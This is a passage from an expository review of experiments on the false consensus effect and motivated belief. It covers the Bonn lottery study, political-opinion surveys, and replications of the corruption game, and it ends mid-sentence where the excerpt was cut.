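The follow-up, *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2012), made the same kind of information harder to find. At the University of Bonn, 128 students played in groups of four, starting with 10 euros each. Any member could call for a lottery, which took 2 euros from each of the four and gave a 10-euro prize to one of them at random. Everyone then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other groups had called for a lottery, and earned 15 euros for an exact answer.

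Some students learned how many of the other three members had called for a lottery. Others learned only how much money they now had, but they could work out the number of lotteries from the last digit, which was 8 for one lottery, 6 for two, 4 for three and 2 for four. Counting their own choices, all four members of a group therefore had the same evidence, so a difference in their choices could not justify a difference in their estimates.

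Before they learned anything, a third set of students guessed what the other three had done, for a 5-euro prize. They later estimated the choices of the 12 with full information. The gaps below are averages over the groups whose members had chosen differently.

| What students knew about the other three | Correct gap (points) | Actual gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33, with a uniform prior | 32 |
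| Their choices, but only by working backwards from the payoff | 0 | 31 |
| Their choices, stated on the screen | 0 | −12 |
| Their choices, stated on the screen after an earlier guess | 0 | −10 |

When the screen stated the choices, students who had called for a lottery gave lower estimates than students who hadn't. As Engelmann and Strobel put it, these students seemed to think that "others are like me, but others are more like others than I am". The lower estimates make sense if students mostly scaled up the numbers they saw. In a group of four where one student called for a lottery, that student saw that none of the other three had, while each of the others saw that one had.

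When students had to work backwards from their payoff, the gap was almost exactly as wide as when they knew nothing. It appeared in all ten mixed groups.

### What people overlook

The students who saw only their payoff mostly don't seem to have tried to work out their group's choices from it. They spent an average of 59 seconds on their estimate, compared with 77 seconds for students who saw the choices on the screen. Only 11 of the 48 later mentioned using their group's choices, and 10 of these had worked them out correctly, so the calculation was easy for those who thought of doing it. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that the false consensus effect comes from neglecting evidence that isn't prominent, not from a special attachment to one's own choice.

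They compared this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to overpay. Each bidder knows her own estimate of the object's value, but forgets that if she wins, everyone else's estimate was probably lower. In both cases people reason from the evidence they can see and forget what they could infer from the result.

If attention to other people's choices matters so much, attention to one's own might too. Dohmen, Quercia and Willrodt (2023), in *A note on salience of own preferences and the consensus effect*, tested this with 286 people who said how they would repay a stranger's trust. They could split 30 euros equally with the stranger, or keep 22 and leave the stranger 8. They also guessed how many of 20 other people would split equally, and could earn 12 euros for a correct guess. Half chose first and half guessed first.

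Among those who chose first, people who split the money thought 57% of others would do the same, and people who kept more thought 33% would split it. Among those who guessed first, the figures were 55% and 34%. An earlier laboratory version by the same researchers had found a stronger effect when people chose first. That result failed to replicate, although they designed this version to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Drawing people's attention to their own choice doesn't seem to widen the gap, perhaps because people who guess first already know what they would do.

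Inattention still can't explain the 1994 results, where the evidence about the 20 students was printed on the page.

### Trust, payment and motive

The students in 1994 may not have believed what they read. If about half of all people would wear the board, the chance of meeting 20 in a row who agreed is roughly one in a million. Krueger and Clement made a similar calculation to show how implausible their students' low estimates were, but a student could reasonably conclude instead that the 20 people were not a random sample. Those who had worn the board might, for instance, be keener to talk about it.

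People who distrust a sample are right to give it less weight, so some of the gap that looks like false consensus would be justified. Engelmann and Strobel avoided this problem by using real choices from people in the same room. That might explain why their participants gave other people's choices so much weight, although none of these experiments varied trust directly.

Payment also differed, since the students in 1994 earned nothing for accuracy. Payment alone clearly doesn't remove the gap. The Bonn students showed a gap of 32 points when they guessed for money without information, and the participants in the study by Dohmen and colleagues showed one of more than 20. Information therefore had most of the effect in Bonn. Its effect may still depend on payment, because people could skim a list of strangers' choices if they had no reason to read it. A survey on mortgage tax relief, *Opinions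 on the Tax Deductibility of Mortgages*, doesn't settle this. According to Engelmann and Strobel, the gap narrowed in that study when people received both arguments and payment, but their estimates became less accurate when they were paid. Researchers still need an experiment that shows people a real and prominent sample and pays only half of them.

Using the sample didn't make the Bonn students more accurate either. Only 6 of the 48 who saw the three other people's choices on the screen gave an exactly correct estimate, compared with 10 of the 48 who saw only their payoff. Three people are a small sample, and the students who saw those people's choices probably made a different error by relying on them too much.

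The Bonn students neglected this easy evidence despite the 15 euros at stake, but they had little to justify about their own choices. Engelmann and Strobel had chosen a lottery partly because neither option was obviously fair or unfair, and each lottery added 2 euros to the group's total. If people overlook evidence this thoroughly when they have no reason to avoid it, a shopper who fails to work out what her colleagues did may simply not have thought about it. Neglect suggests a motive only if people take steps to avoid unwelcome evidence, or neglect it more than welcome evidence that is just as easy to find.

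Proto and Sgroi raised a different objection, that laboratory samples are unlike anything people meet in ordinary life. The students they studied were biased even about height, but nobody had given them a fair sample in a convenient form. The Bonn experiment shows that people can use a fair sample when they get one, but they may still have a lasting bias in daily life.

### The 2025 null result

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, people's own preferences had no significant correlation with those they expected in others. This is weaker evidence against projection than it looks, because the researchers had to estimate each person's preferences from about 60 choices. When they tested their method on simulated people with known preferences, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.86 for concern about the partner's payoff, but only at 0.60 for guilt about being ahead. Such errors make correlations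 look smaller than they are. The average correlation in the 1985 meta-analysis was 0.31. If the true correlation between people's own concern for others and the concern they expect were that large, and the method measured both equally well, the correlation in the data would be about 0.31 × 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.23. With 73 participants, that is on the border of statistical significance, so the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an ordinary consensus effect on the preference it measured best. For guilt, the correlation would shrink to about 0.11.

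A true correlation of zero would also be a problem for the inference account, at least for the beliefs people hold before they see a partner choose, because their own preferences are then among the best evidence they have.

### How much of the effect is false

Whether people give their own choice too much weight depends mostly on what they know about others and how easily they can use it. When they know almost nothing, as with a new lottery or an odd request from an experimenter, people who make opposite choices typically differ by 20 to 32 percentage points in their estimates of how common a given choice is. Correct inference from a uniform prior allows a gap of 33 points, so these gaps don't show that people overweight their own choice. On familiar matters such as height, people should have much narrower priors, and a wide gap is harder to justify.

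When people have evidence about others but must work out what it implies for themselves, nearly the whole gap can be false, as it was for the 31-point gap in Bonn. When people are shown a real sample directly and paid for accuracy, the false part disappears and can even reverse. The 1994 experiments fall in between. Subtracting the correct gap leaves a false gap of about 11 points when students read about 20 strangers and 12 points when they read about one. These figures assume that the students trusted what they read and otherwise had the same relevant knowledge.

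People with nothing to justify can differ by 30 points just because they overlooked something, so a researcher looking for a motive has to make the evidence equally easy for everyone to notice.

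## Do people project more when it protects their self-image?

If people project to protect their self-image, they should project strongly for faults, failures and disputed opinions, and weakly or even in reverse for talents and good deeds. A shopper who is ashamed of keeping the extra money would like to think that many people keep it, while one who walked two miles in the rain to return it would rather think that few people would do the same. The inference and egocentric accounts don't predict this difference, because a person's talents are evidence about other people just as their faults are.

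### Talents and good deeds

Marks (1984), in *Thinking One's Abilities Are Unique and One's Opinions Are Common*, asked some students to write down their best ability and estimate what percentage of their peers were very good at it. Others wrote down an opinion that mattered to them and estimated how many of their peers would agree. He then showed these statements to a second group of students, who also estimated how common each ability or opinion was. The first students gave lower estimates than the second group for their own best ability and higher estimates for their own opinion. Jennifer Campbell reported a similar difference between opinions and abilities in 1986.

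The split fits the motive account, but a change of wording reversed the result for opinions. When some of Marks's students estimated how many people held their opinion, rather than how many would agree with it, they tended to guess too low. If people overestimate agreement because they want others to share their views, they should do so under either wording. Perhaps the most flattering opinion is one that few people have thought of but most would accept on hearing it. But if the motive account can explain both results this easily, neither result tests it well.

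The question about abilities also covered an unusual case, because students named the one thing they did best. A good chess player knows how much it takes to be very good at chess, and may put the share of very good players at 5%. Someone who barely plays might call any competent player very good and say 15%. They could give these different answers even if they agreed completely about how well people play.

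People also tend to rate themselves above average. Chambers and Windschitl (2004) argued in *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments* that limits on how people process information can cause this, even without vanity. For example, people comparing themselves with others may think mostly about themselves. Justin Kruger found in 1999 that people tend to rate themselves above average at easy things, such as using a computer mouse, and below average at hard ones, such as juggling. A wish to feel superior would not explain the below-average ratings.

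Jerry Suls and C. K. Wan introduced the term "false uniqueness effect" in 1987, after finding that people with few fears underestimated how many of their peers also had few. A year later, with Glenn Sanders, they reported the same error among people with healthy habits. They were comparing estimates with the true figure. This is a different result from the reversed gap that Galesic and colleagues produced by changing the question, though psychologists use the same name for both. A group can even show false uniqueness in Suls and Wan's sense while the usual false consensus effect is present. Suppose that 80% of students have few fears:

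| Who estimates | Estimated share with few fears | Estimated share of own group | True share of own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with few fears | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Students with many fears | 55% | 45% | 20% |

Both groups guess too close to 50%, so the calm students underestimate how many people are calm and the fearful students overestimate how many are fearful. Each group therefore seems to believe what flatters or comforts it, even though the calm students still give a higher estimate of how many people are calm than the fearful students do. Desirable traits are often common, so cautious guesses about them can look like a wish to be special.

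In most such studies, the "true" figure comes from what people report about themselves, and they may exaggerate their good behaviour. *I'm wearing a mask, but are they?* (Adaryukov, Grunevski and colleagues, 2022) checked students' reports against direct observation. In December 2020, 1,704 students at the University of Kansas reported how often they and other students had worn masks on campus during two weeks in November. Over roughly the same period, observers at six places on campus had recorded whether 1,136 people were masked. Students said they had worn a mask 92% of the time, close to the 93.7% of people observed wearing one, but they gave lower figures for other students, underestimating how often those students wore masks.

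So the students underestimated how common their good behaviour was. They may have done so out of vanity, or because a single bare face in a room of masked ones is easy to notice and remember. More conservative students saw their own behaviour as closer to other people's. This could also happen without a motive, because someone who wears a mask less often will be closer to a low estimate of how often others wear one.

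A more direct test is to measure how much people want to be special, as *The Liberal Illusion of Uniqueness* (Stern, West and Schmitt, 2014) did. In two American studies, liberals underestimated how similar they were to other liberals, while moderates and conservatives overestimated their similarity to their own groups. Liberals also had a stronger desire to feel unique, which statistically explained the difference. But the liberals' underestimation, which was the most distinctive evidence for a motive, did not replicate in *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus*, a preregistered study of 1,005 participants. All three groups overestimated agreement within their own group, liberals least and conservatives most. Liberals again scored higher on the desire to feel unique.

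### Strong opinions and perceived majorities

People may find it reassuring to be in the majority, because agreement suggests that they are right. If this is why they overestimate agreement, they should overestimate it most on questions they care about.

In January 2023, the Israeli government proposed to reduce the power of the Supreme Court, and large protests followed. Simunovic, Dorfman and Katzir (2024), in *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform*, surveyed 498 Israeli Jews and sorted them into a camp for the reform and a camp against it. That May, participants estimated how Israelis were divided:

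| Camp | Estimated support | Estimated opposition | Estimated share with no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the reform | 50.8% | 32.3% | 16.8% |
| Against the reform | 31.1% | 53.5% | 15.4% |

Each camp thought it was the majority. The two camps' estimates of support differed by about 20 points, as did their estimates of opposition. The researchers measured how extreme people's views were by how far their answers on whether the reform threatened democracy lay from the middle of the scale. The difference between the camps was significant among people with extreme views, but not among those with moderate or neutral ones.

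Simunovic and colleagues took this as a sign of motivated reasoning, but a link with extreme views is weak evidence of a motive. People with neutral views barely favor either side, so any account predicts little gap between them. People with strong views are also more likely to be thinking about the issue when they make an estimate, and may have friends and read newspapers that share their views. The study did not measure whom people talked to or what they read.

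Burghartswieser and Rothmund (2021) addressed this question in *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*. In spring 2016, 897 Germans answered questions about asylum seekers and estimated how many people in Germany were more critical of asylum than they were, and how many were more open to it. The study compared these estimates with each person's actual position in the sample. Someone who was more critical than 90% of the sample, but thought they were more critical than only 60% of Germans, would score 30 points of truly false consensus.

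Projection averaged 39.9 points among people who often heard strong statements on their own side but rarely on the other. It averaged 12.7 among those who mostly heard the other side, and about 22 among those who often heard both sides or neither. People's sources of information could therefore explain a large difference in projection, whether or not they want to be in the majority. The study can't establish this, because people reported their own exposure, and those who believe that everyone agrees with them may also remember hearing more agreement.

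The German results only partly support the idea that people with extreme views live among like-minded people. People far to the left or right were no more likely than moderates to hear mainly their own side. Conservatives were more likely to, with the predicted chance rising from about 10% at the left end of the scale to over 50% at the right. Conservatives' greater sense of threat from the refugee crisis explained part of this pattern. If people seek out agreement because they feel threatened, that motive could affect their estimates by influencing whom they spend time with, as Bénabou and Henkel suggested.

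People with more extreme views also get higher scores of this kind almost automatically. Suppose all the participants had no idea where they stood and placed themselves in the middle. Someone at the 95th percentile would then score 45, someone at the 55th would score 5, and the average would be about 25. The actual average was about 26, and scores rose by 0.9 points for every point of distance from the middle. Much of the overall effect may therefore reflect only that people don't know how unusual their views are. But this doesn't explain the difference between people who heard their own side and people who heard the other, which remained when the researchers controlled for distance from the middle.

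An experiment can change what people read without changing what they want to believe. Zubrod and colleagues describe one by Luzsa and Mayr (2021), in which people who saw news feeds that matched their views, with visible "likes", overestimated public support for those views. People who were very interested in the topic were more sceptical of these signs of agreement. If interest in a topic mainly made people want others to share their views, the most interested people should have been the least sceptical.

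### Reward and restraint in the brain

If people enjoy believing that others agree with them, brain regions that respond to rewards might be more active when people project. Welborn, Gunter and colleagues looked for this activity in 28 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Neural Correlates of the False Consensus Effect*. Some of the same researchers later carried out the scans of the default mode network. The students estimated the average student's attitude to issues such as abortion rights and daily flossing on a scale from 0 to 100. On some issues, they first saw an attitude that supposedly belonged to another student. The researchers had made up this attitude to be close to either the participant's own attitude or the true average.

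On average, the students' estimates missed the true average by 12.2 points in the direction of their own attitude. Students with larger errors had more activity in two reward regions, the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, while those with smaller errors had more activity in a region that helps people control their emotions. Together with response times, activity in the chosen regions accounted for half of the variation between students, though five random predictors would account for about 19% on average in a sample of 28.

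The researchers acknowledged that projecting might cause the reward activity, rather than the other way around. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is also active when people think about themselves, which they would also do if the egocentric account were right. Students who considered their attitudes more important did not project more. The correlation was −0.19, which was not significant but makes a strong positive relationship unlikely.

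The 12 points don't measure bias alone either. To tell projection from accuracy, the researchers used only issues on which a student's attitude was at least 15 points from the average. On these issues, a student who correctly used her own attitude as evidence would still tend to guess an average too close to it, just as Dawes's researcher would overestimate students' average weight after happening to sample heavy ones.

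The invented attitudes provide better evidence of a motive. The average error was 10.3 points when students saw no one else's attitude, 19.1 when they saw one like their own, and 8.3 when they saw one close to the true average. Seeing agreement raised the error by 8.8 points, while seeing disagreement lowered it by only 2. Some of this difference is expected, because the agreeing attitude could be further from what students would have guessed anyway. But for the changes to be in proportion to those distances, students' own attitudes would have had to lie about 54 points from the average, a very long way on a 100-point scale. Students seem to have given more weight to agreement, perhaps because they welcomed it or because they found it more believable when it fitted what they already thought.

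### Whether the choice comes before the estimate

The 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues found no sign that people raise their estimates to defend a choice they have already declared. If anything, the effect was larger when people gave their estimates before choosing. Estimates may therefore influence choices, so that people who have just written that most others would sign a release may become more willing to sign it themselves.

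A Stanford dissertation, *The false consensus effect: projection or conformity?*, argues that conformity of this kind explains the whole effect. In one of its studies, changing what people believed about others' attitudes changed their own attitudes. Another study followed people over time and found that their beliefs about others influenced their later attitudes, but found no influence of their attitudes on their later beliefs about others.

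If this is right, political surveys are weak evidence of projection of any kind, because an Israeli who thinks that most people oppose the reform may come to oppose it for that reason. But conformity can't explain every gap. At Warwick, tall students gave higher estimates of other people's height than short students did, and those beliefs can't have affected the students' own height.

### Threats assigned at random

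To avoid these problems, a researcher can decide at random who feels threatened. The two groups should then have similar friends, read similar newspapers and hold equally strong opinions, so a difference in their estimates must come from the threat.

Failure is the classic threat to self-image. Steven Sherman, Clark Presson and Laurie Chassin reported in 1984 that people who had failed at a task projected their result onto others more than people who had succeeded. People who have just failed have an obvious reason to hope the task is hard for everyone. Experimenters can assign failure at random by giving false marks.

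But failing also tells people something about how often others fail, and it can be stronger evidence than succeeding. Suppose people expect a quarter of their peers to fail, and the variance of their prior is 0.03. By Bayes's rule, someone who fails should raise her estimate of failures by 0.03 ÷ 0.25, from 25% to 37%. Someone who succeeds should raise her estimate of successes by only 0.03 ÷ 0.75, from 75% to 79%. Failure moves the estimate three times as far because it was more surprising, even though neither person wants to believe anything in particular.

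A comparison with people who watch a stranger's result would help, since they get similar evidence without the embarrassment. To suggest that people are protecting their self-image, the difference between how much they learn from their own result and from a stranger's would have to be larger for failure than for success. Showing only that people learn more from their own failure than from a stranger's would not be enough, because Krueger and Clement found that people give strangers too little weight even when nothing is at stake.

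A threat that carries no information about other people avoids this difficulty. *Whistling in the Dark* (1996) reports two field experiments that used a reminder of death to test terror management theory. The theory holds that people's worldview protects them from anxiety about dying, and that they need others to share it to keep believing in it. Interviewers stopped people 100 metres before a funeral home, directly in front of it, or 100 metres after it. In Germany, they asked what percentage of Germans shared the person's opinion on changing the constitution to restrict immigration. In the United States, they asked about teaching Christian values in public schools.

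In both countries, people with the minority opinion estimated more agreement in front of the funeral home than before reaching it or after passing it. A funeral home offers no evidence about immigration policy or schools, so the inference account can't easily explain the difference. Interviewing people on both sides of the building also makes it less likely that the difference came from who was walking down the street. The building might have distracted people, but if distraction had made them rely more on their own opinion, those in the majority should have raised their estimates too. But distracted people might also guess closer to 50%, which would raise a low estimate even if they weren't seeking comfort.

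Findings about reminders of death have not replicated well since then. *Many Labs 4*, in which a group of laboratories repeated another well-known experiment on terror management theory, could not reproduce its result. That experiment measured how Americans judged writers who praised or criticised their country, not how many people they thought agreed with them, so the failed replication doesn't refute the funeral-home studies. But it does make them weaker evidence that people project in order to feel less alone.

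## Do people think worse of others when that excuses taking from them?

Experimenters can randomly assign a financial motive more easily than a failure or a fear of death. They can let some people take a lot from a partner and others only a little, then ask them all what they think the partner did. If people use strategic cynicism to excuse themselves, those who can take more should think worse of the partner. Di Tella and colleagues introduced their experiment on this with the French proverb that a man who wants to drown his dog accuses it of rabies.

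### The corruption game

Students at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina played the corruption game in pairs. Each player first earned 10 tokens by finding patterns in rows of ones and zeros. One player, the allocator, then decided how to divide the pair's 20 tokens. The other, the seller, chose whether to sell all the tokens to the experimenter for 2 pesos each, or for 1 peso each plus a side payment of 10 pesos that he alone received. Neither player knew what the other had chosen. Di Tella and colleagues had in mind an official who takes a bribe to sell a public company too cheaply, but their instructions never mentioned bribes or corruption.

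Suppose the allocator takes 4 of the seller's tokens, leaving her with 14 and him with 6. At the high price, she gets 28 pesos and he gets 12. If he accepts the side payment, she gets 14 and he gets 6 + 10 = 16, so he gains 4 pesos and she loses 14. An allocator who expects the seller to accept may feel that he deserves to lose some tokens.

The researchers randomly assigned allocators to a low limit, which let them move up to two tokens, or a high limit, which let them move up to eight. Sellers didn't know about these limits because their instructions, which the allocators also read, didn't mention any. Sellers should therefore behave the same way whatever their allocator's limit, and allocators should expect them to. But high-limit allocators can take more, so they have more to excuse.

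After dividing the tokens, allocators said whether they thought their own seller had accepted the side payment. They earned nothing for getting this right. They then estimated what share of all the sellers in the room had accepted it, choosing from ten brackets between 0–10% and 90–100%, and earned 5 pesos if they were correct.

Low-limit allocators took 1.5 tokens on average, and high-limit allocators took 6. Of the low-limit allocators, 47% thought their own seller had accepted the side payment, compared with 87% of the high-limit allocators. High-limit allocators' estimates of the share of all sellers who accepted were also 20 percentage points higher, but with 15 people in each group, this difference was only marginally significant. Allocators who took more were less satisfied with the morality of their choices, so any excuse they found doesn't seem to have fully reassured them.

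The game's weakness was that accepting the side payment gained the seller one peso for every token the allocator took. He could lose by accepting only if she gave tokens away, so a sensible allocator might expect almost any seller to accept. Di Tella and colleagues preferred a modified game, in which tokens were worth 1.50 pesos each, or 0.50 with a side payment of 5 pesos. Accepting now benefited the seller only if the allocator took more than five tokens, which made his choice harder to predict and left more room for convenient beliefs.

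The modified game had 65 allocators and gave similar results. Of the low-limit allocators, 48% thought their own seller had accepted the side payment, compared with 85% of the high-limit allocators. On average, the low-limit allocators estimated that 48% of all sellers had accepted it, while the high-limit allocators estimated 64%. This time both differences were clearly significant.

### Taking first in self-defence

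Ging-Jehli and colleagues designed their own test before they knew of the corruption game. In their pre-emptive taking game, Ann and Bob start with 10 tokens each. Ann can take any even number of tokens from Bob. Bob sees how many she took and can then take tokens from her, but each one costs him half a token. He can't spend more than he has left, so the more Ann takes, the fewer he can take from her.

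Suppose Ann takes 6 of Bob's 10 tokens, which leaves her with 16 and him with 4. If Bob spends all 4 to take 8 from her, they both end with 8. If she takes only 2, she has 12 and Bob has 8. He can then spend 6 to take all 12, leaving her with nothing and himself with 14. If she takes all 10, he has none left to spend, so she keeps 20.

If Ann is purely selfish, she takes everything. But if she wants the money and doesn't want to rob a harmless person, she has a motive to believe that Bob is greedy, because taking from him then looks like self-defence.

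The researchers ran the game in Zurich in 2015 with 80 people in each role and 80 neutral observers who had no tokens at stake. Each Bob said how many tokens he would take back for each amount Ann might take. Each Ann decided how many tokens to take and then guessed Bob's answers. The observers also guessed Bob's answers, and a correct guess earned a few francs.

| Tokens Ann takes | Most Bob can take | What Bobs took on average | Anns' guess | Observers' guess |
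|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The Anns took 8 tokens on average, and 50 of the 80 took everything. Yet their guesses were very close to the observers' guesses and to what the Bobs did. They differed significantly from the observers' guesses only in the last row, where the Anns expected slightly less greed.

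Anns who took everything guessed that Bob would take 8.2 tokens on average from an Ann who had taken nothing, while the other Anns guessed 4.2. Ging-Jehli and colleagues thought the more likely reason was that Anns who already feared Bob took more from him. If the greedy Anns had instead talked themselves into a worse opinion of Bob to excuse their taking, the average guess among all the Anns should have been well above the observers' average, and it wasn't.

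The experiment could still have missed a moderate bias. The guesses varied so widely that the true difference between Anns and observers in the first row could have been as large as about 1.75 tokens. In the last two rows, the Bobs took nearly everything they could, so nobody could exaggerate their greed by much. Anns who wanted to call their taking self-defence may also have had little need to exaggerate, because Bobs on average took more than half the tokens of an Ann who had taken nothing from them.

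### Too rosy when there is little to take

Di Tella and colleagues had tested for a relative bias by comparing two groups of allocators, while Ging-Jehli and colleagues had tested for an absolute bias by comparing players' beliefs with observers' beliefs and with the truth. When Ging-Jehli and colleagues compared the Argentine allocators' estimates with what the sellers had done, the high-limit allocators, who had the most to excuse, looked nearly right rather than cynical. The low-limit allocators were much too trusting. In the first experiment, 75% of sellers accepted the side payment, while high-limit allocators estimated 69% and low-limit allocators 49%. In the modified game, 66% accepted it, and the estimates were 64% and 48%.

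These comparisons depend on how one reads the brackets. An early draft by Di Tella and colleagues recorded each bracket by its upper end and gave the two averages in the first experiment as 59% and 79%. Ging-Jehli and colleagues give figures ten points lower, as if they had used the lower ends. The midpoints would give 54% and 74%, which again makes the high-limit allocators almost exactly right. With differences this small, these data can't show whether the high-limit allocators were slightly too cynical or slightly too trusting.

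Asking observers the same question avoids this problem. In 2016, Ging-Jehli and colleagues repeated the modified game in Zurich with 106 allocators and 106 sellers. Another 55 people read the instructions an allocator had received and answered the same two questions. Like the allocators, they earned 6 francs for each correct answer.

| Who answered | Thought the one seller they judged had accepted | Estimated share of all sellers who accepted |
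|---|---|---|
| Low-limit allocators | 19% | 33% |
| High-limit allocators | 49% | 47% |
| Observers | 44% | 46% |

The true share was 42%. High-limit allocators thought worse of sellers than low-limit allocators did, so the Argentine finding held up in a different country and with much higher payments. The high-limit allocators' answers were very close to the observers'. Only the low-limit allocators differed significantly from the observers, and they thought better of sellers. The study could have missed an absolute bias of up to about 12 points in the estimate for all sellers.

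The first column, which reports answers about one seller, can show that two groups differ, but a group isn't accurate merely because its share of suspicious answers matches the share of corrupt sellers. If everyone had correctly believed that 42% of sellers accepted the side payment, everyone should have guessed that a particular seller had refused it, and every figure in the column would have been 0%.

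Ging-Jehli and colleagues explain the pattern with their model, in which people want to think well of someone who receives money but also want an excuse to take from them. Low-limit allocators have more reason to think well of the seller because they have to leave him at least eight of his ten tokens.

This makes it hard to say whether the high-limit allocators deceived themselves. Perhaps people who deal with a partner start out too trusting, and the wish for an excuse made the high-limit allocators more realistic. In that case their belief was motivated but happened to be accurate. Or perhaps they believed what an observer would believe, and only the low-limit allocators bent their beliefs.

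Di Tella and colleagues had tried to measure what allocators believe when they have no choice of their own to justify. In an extra version of the modified game, they forced allocators to take a fixed number of tokens. These allocators estimated that 56% of sellers had accepted the side payment. By that standard, high-limit allocators in the main experiment, who estimated 64%, were 8 points too cynical, and low-limit allocators, who estimated 48%, were 8 points too trusting.

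But Ging-Jehli and colleagues gave several reasons to distrust this standard. The forced allocators still had a partner they might want to think well of. Their sellers also faced a different decision, because the allocator no longer chose anything. And there were only about 15 usable answers.

### A reversal in Cologne and a partial success in Pittsburgh

Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated the basic game with 118 people in Cologne, 59 of them allocators. This was about twice as many as in the original, and enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The result was the opposite of the original. Of the low-limit allocators, 86% thought their own seller had accepted the side payment, compared with 57% of the high-limit allocators, a statistically significant difference. The paid estimates for all sellers leaned in the same direction, but their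 averages did not differ significantly. The side payment was actually accepted by 80% of the sellers.

Verrina had changed several details of the design:

- **The side payment was larger.** Tokens were worth 50 cents each, or 25 cents with a side payment of 5 euros. Relative to the value of the tokens, this was twice the original side payment, so a seller gained at least 2.50 euros by accepting even if the allocator took nothing.
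- **Allocators knew their limit from the start.** In the original basic game, they discovered it only when they came to divide the tokens, without any explanation.
- **The wording was neutral.** The original instructions told allocators that the experimenter would prefer the seller to choose the low price.
- **Allocators estimated a number of sellers.** They knew how many sellers were in the room and earned 3 euros for naming exactly how many had accepted. In the original, some brackets could contain no possible answer and others more than one.
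- **Players earned their tokens differently.** They moved sliders on a screen instead of searching for patterns.

The larger side payment is probably the most important change. When accepting is so obviously profitable, it is weaker evidence about a seller's character, and an allocator may not feel that it entitles her to his tokens. The larger payment could also explain why suspicion was so common, but not why high-limit allocators were less suspicious than low-limit ones. Knowing the limit from the start should, if anything, have strengthened a motivated bias, since people in Babcock's lawsuit study were more biased when they learned their side before reading the evidence.

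Verrina then separated allocators who had taken at least one token from those who had split the tokens equally. Those who took tokens estimated that about 81% of sellers had accepted the side payment, whichever limit they had, which is almost exactly right. The difference between the limits came from allocators who split the tokens equally. In that group, those with the low limit were more suspicious. They had nothing to excuse, so the wish for an excuse can't easily explain the difference. Comparisons like this are weak, though, because the allocators chose which group they were in.

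In *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the modified game as part of a graduate course at the University of Pittsburgh. They had 77 allocators, which gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. High-limit allocators were 22.5 percentage points more likely than low-limit allocators to think their own seller had accepted the side payment, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Their estimates of how many sellers overall had accepted were only 3 points higher, which could easily have been chance.

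The table puts the four studies together.

| Study | Allocators | Suspected own seller, low limit | Suspected own seller, high limit | Estimate for all sellers, low limit | Estimate for all sellers, high limit | Sellers who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and colleagues, basic game | 30 | 47% | 87% | 49% | 69% | 75% |
| Di Tella and colleagues, modified game | 65 | 48% | 85% | 48% | 64% | 66% |
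| Ging-Jehli and colleagues, modified game | 106 | 19% | 49% | 33% | 47% | 42% |
| Verrina, basic game | 59 | 86% | 57% | – | Lower, not significantly | 80% |
| Ahumada and colleagues, modified game | 77 | – | 22.5 points higher | – | 3 points higher | 26% |

Across the three replications, weighted by number of allocators, high-limit allocators were about 13 points more likely to suspect their own seller, roughly a third of the 37-point difference in the original modified game. Both replications of the modified game found a sizeable difference in the same direction as the original, but the only replication of the basic game found a sizeable difference in the opposite direction. The average is therefore of little use for predicting what the next experiment would find.

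The false consensus effect is about people's estimates of how common a choice is, so the estimates for all sellers matter more here than suspicion of one partner. The evidence on those estimates is weaker. The Zurich replication found the original difference of about 15 points. The Pittsburgh result is compatible with anything from a 7-point difference in the opposite direction to a 13-point difference in the expected one, which makes an effect of the original size unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

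Ahumada and colleagues suggested two reasons why beliefs about all sellers barely changed. First, people may distort their beliefs only as far as they need to, and an allocator needs to think badly only of the person she takes from. Second, the Pittsburgh instructions stated explicitly that sellers didn't know the limit, whereas allocators in the original study had to infer this from the sellers' instructions.

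People in Pittsburgh did use another kind of excuse. In the same sessions, and in others that tested attitudes to risk, participants could choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a children's hospital, or $5 for each. Only 17% chose the selfish option when they could see both amounts. When they had to press a button to see what the hospital would get, 55% of those facing the same amounts chose it. This 38-point difference was almost the same as in the original experiment on avoiding such information, by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang. So participants readily excused themselves by not finding out how their choice would affect the hospital, but the evidence that they thought worse of a partner was much weaker.

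Ahumada and colleagues also checked whether people who used one excuse tended to use the other, and found no sign that they did. But they could compare only 35 high-limit allocators, too few to rule out a modest link.

### Could allocators be projecting their own greed?

A high-limit allocator who has just taken six tokens has seen herself act greedily and may conclude that people, including her seller, are greedy. A low-limit allocator who has taken one token may conclude that people are fairly decent. High-limit allocators would then think worse of sellers even if nobody wanted an excuse.

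Correct inference from one's own choice can't easily produce this result. Suppose all allocators start by thinking that half of sellers are greedy. Half of the high-limit allocators discover that they are greedy and raise their estimate to 60%, while the other half discover that they are generous and lower it to 40%. Their average is still 50%, the same as if they had discovered nothing. Learning about themselves can spread people's estimates out, but it shifts the average only if most of them are surprised in the same direction, for instance by how greedy they are.

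Egocentric projection could produce it more easily. A low-limit allocator might forget that she couldn't have taken more and treat the small amount she took as a sign of what people are like, sellers included. This would explain why the low-limit allocators had the wrong beliefs, and why observers, who had made no choice about taking, were about right.

In the early draft of the Argentine study, 12 of the 15 high-limit allocators took more than two tokens, and all 12 thought their seller had accepted the side payment. Of the three who took two or fewer, only one thought so. Di Tella and colleagues saw this as support for motivated belief, since the limit seemed to change the beliefs only of people who had something to excuse. But false consensus could also explain the result, because greedier allocators would both take more and expect their sellers to be greedy too.

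People may also project what they know. Economists call this information projection, or the curse of knowledge, and Ging-Jehli and colleagues note in passing that the design leaves it open. Allocators know their limit and may forget that sellers don't. In the modified game, this mistake would matter a great deal:

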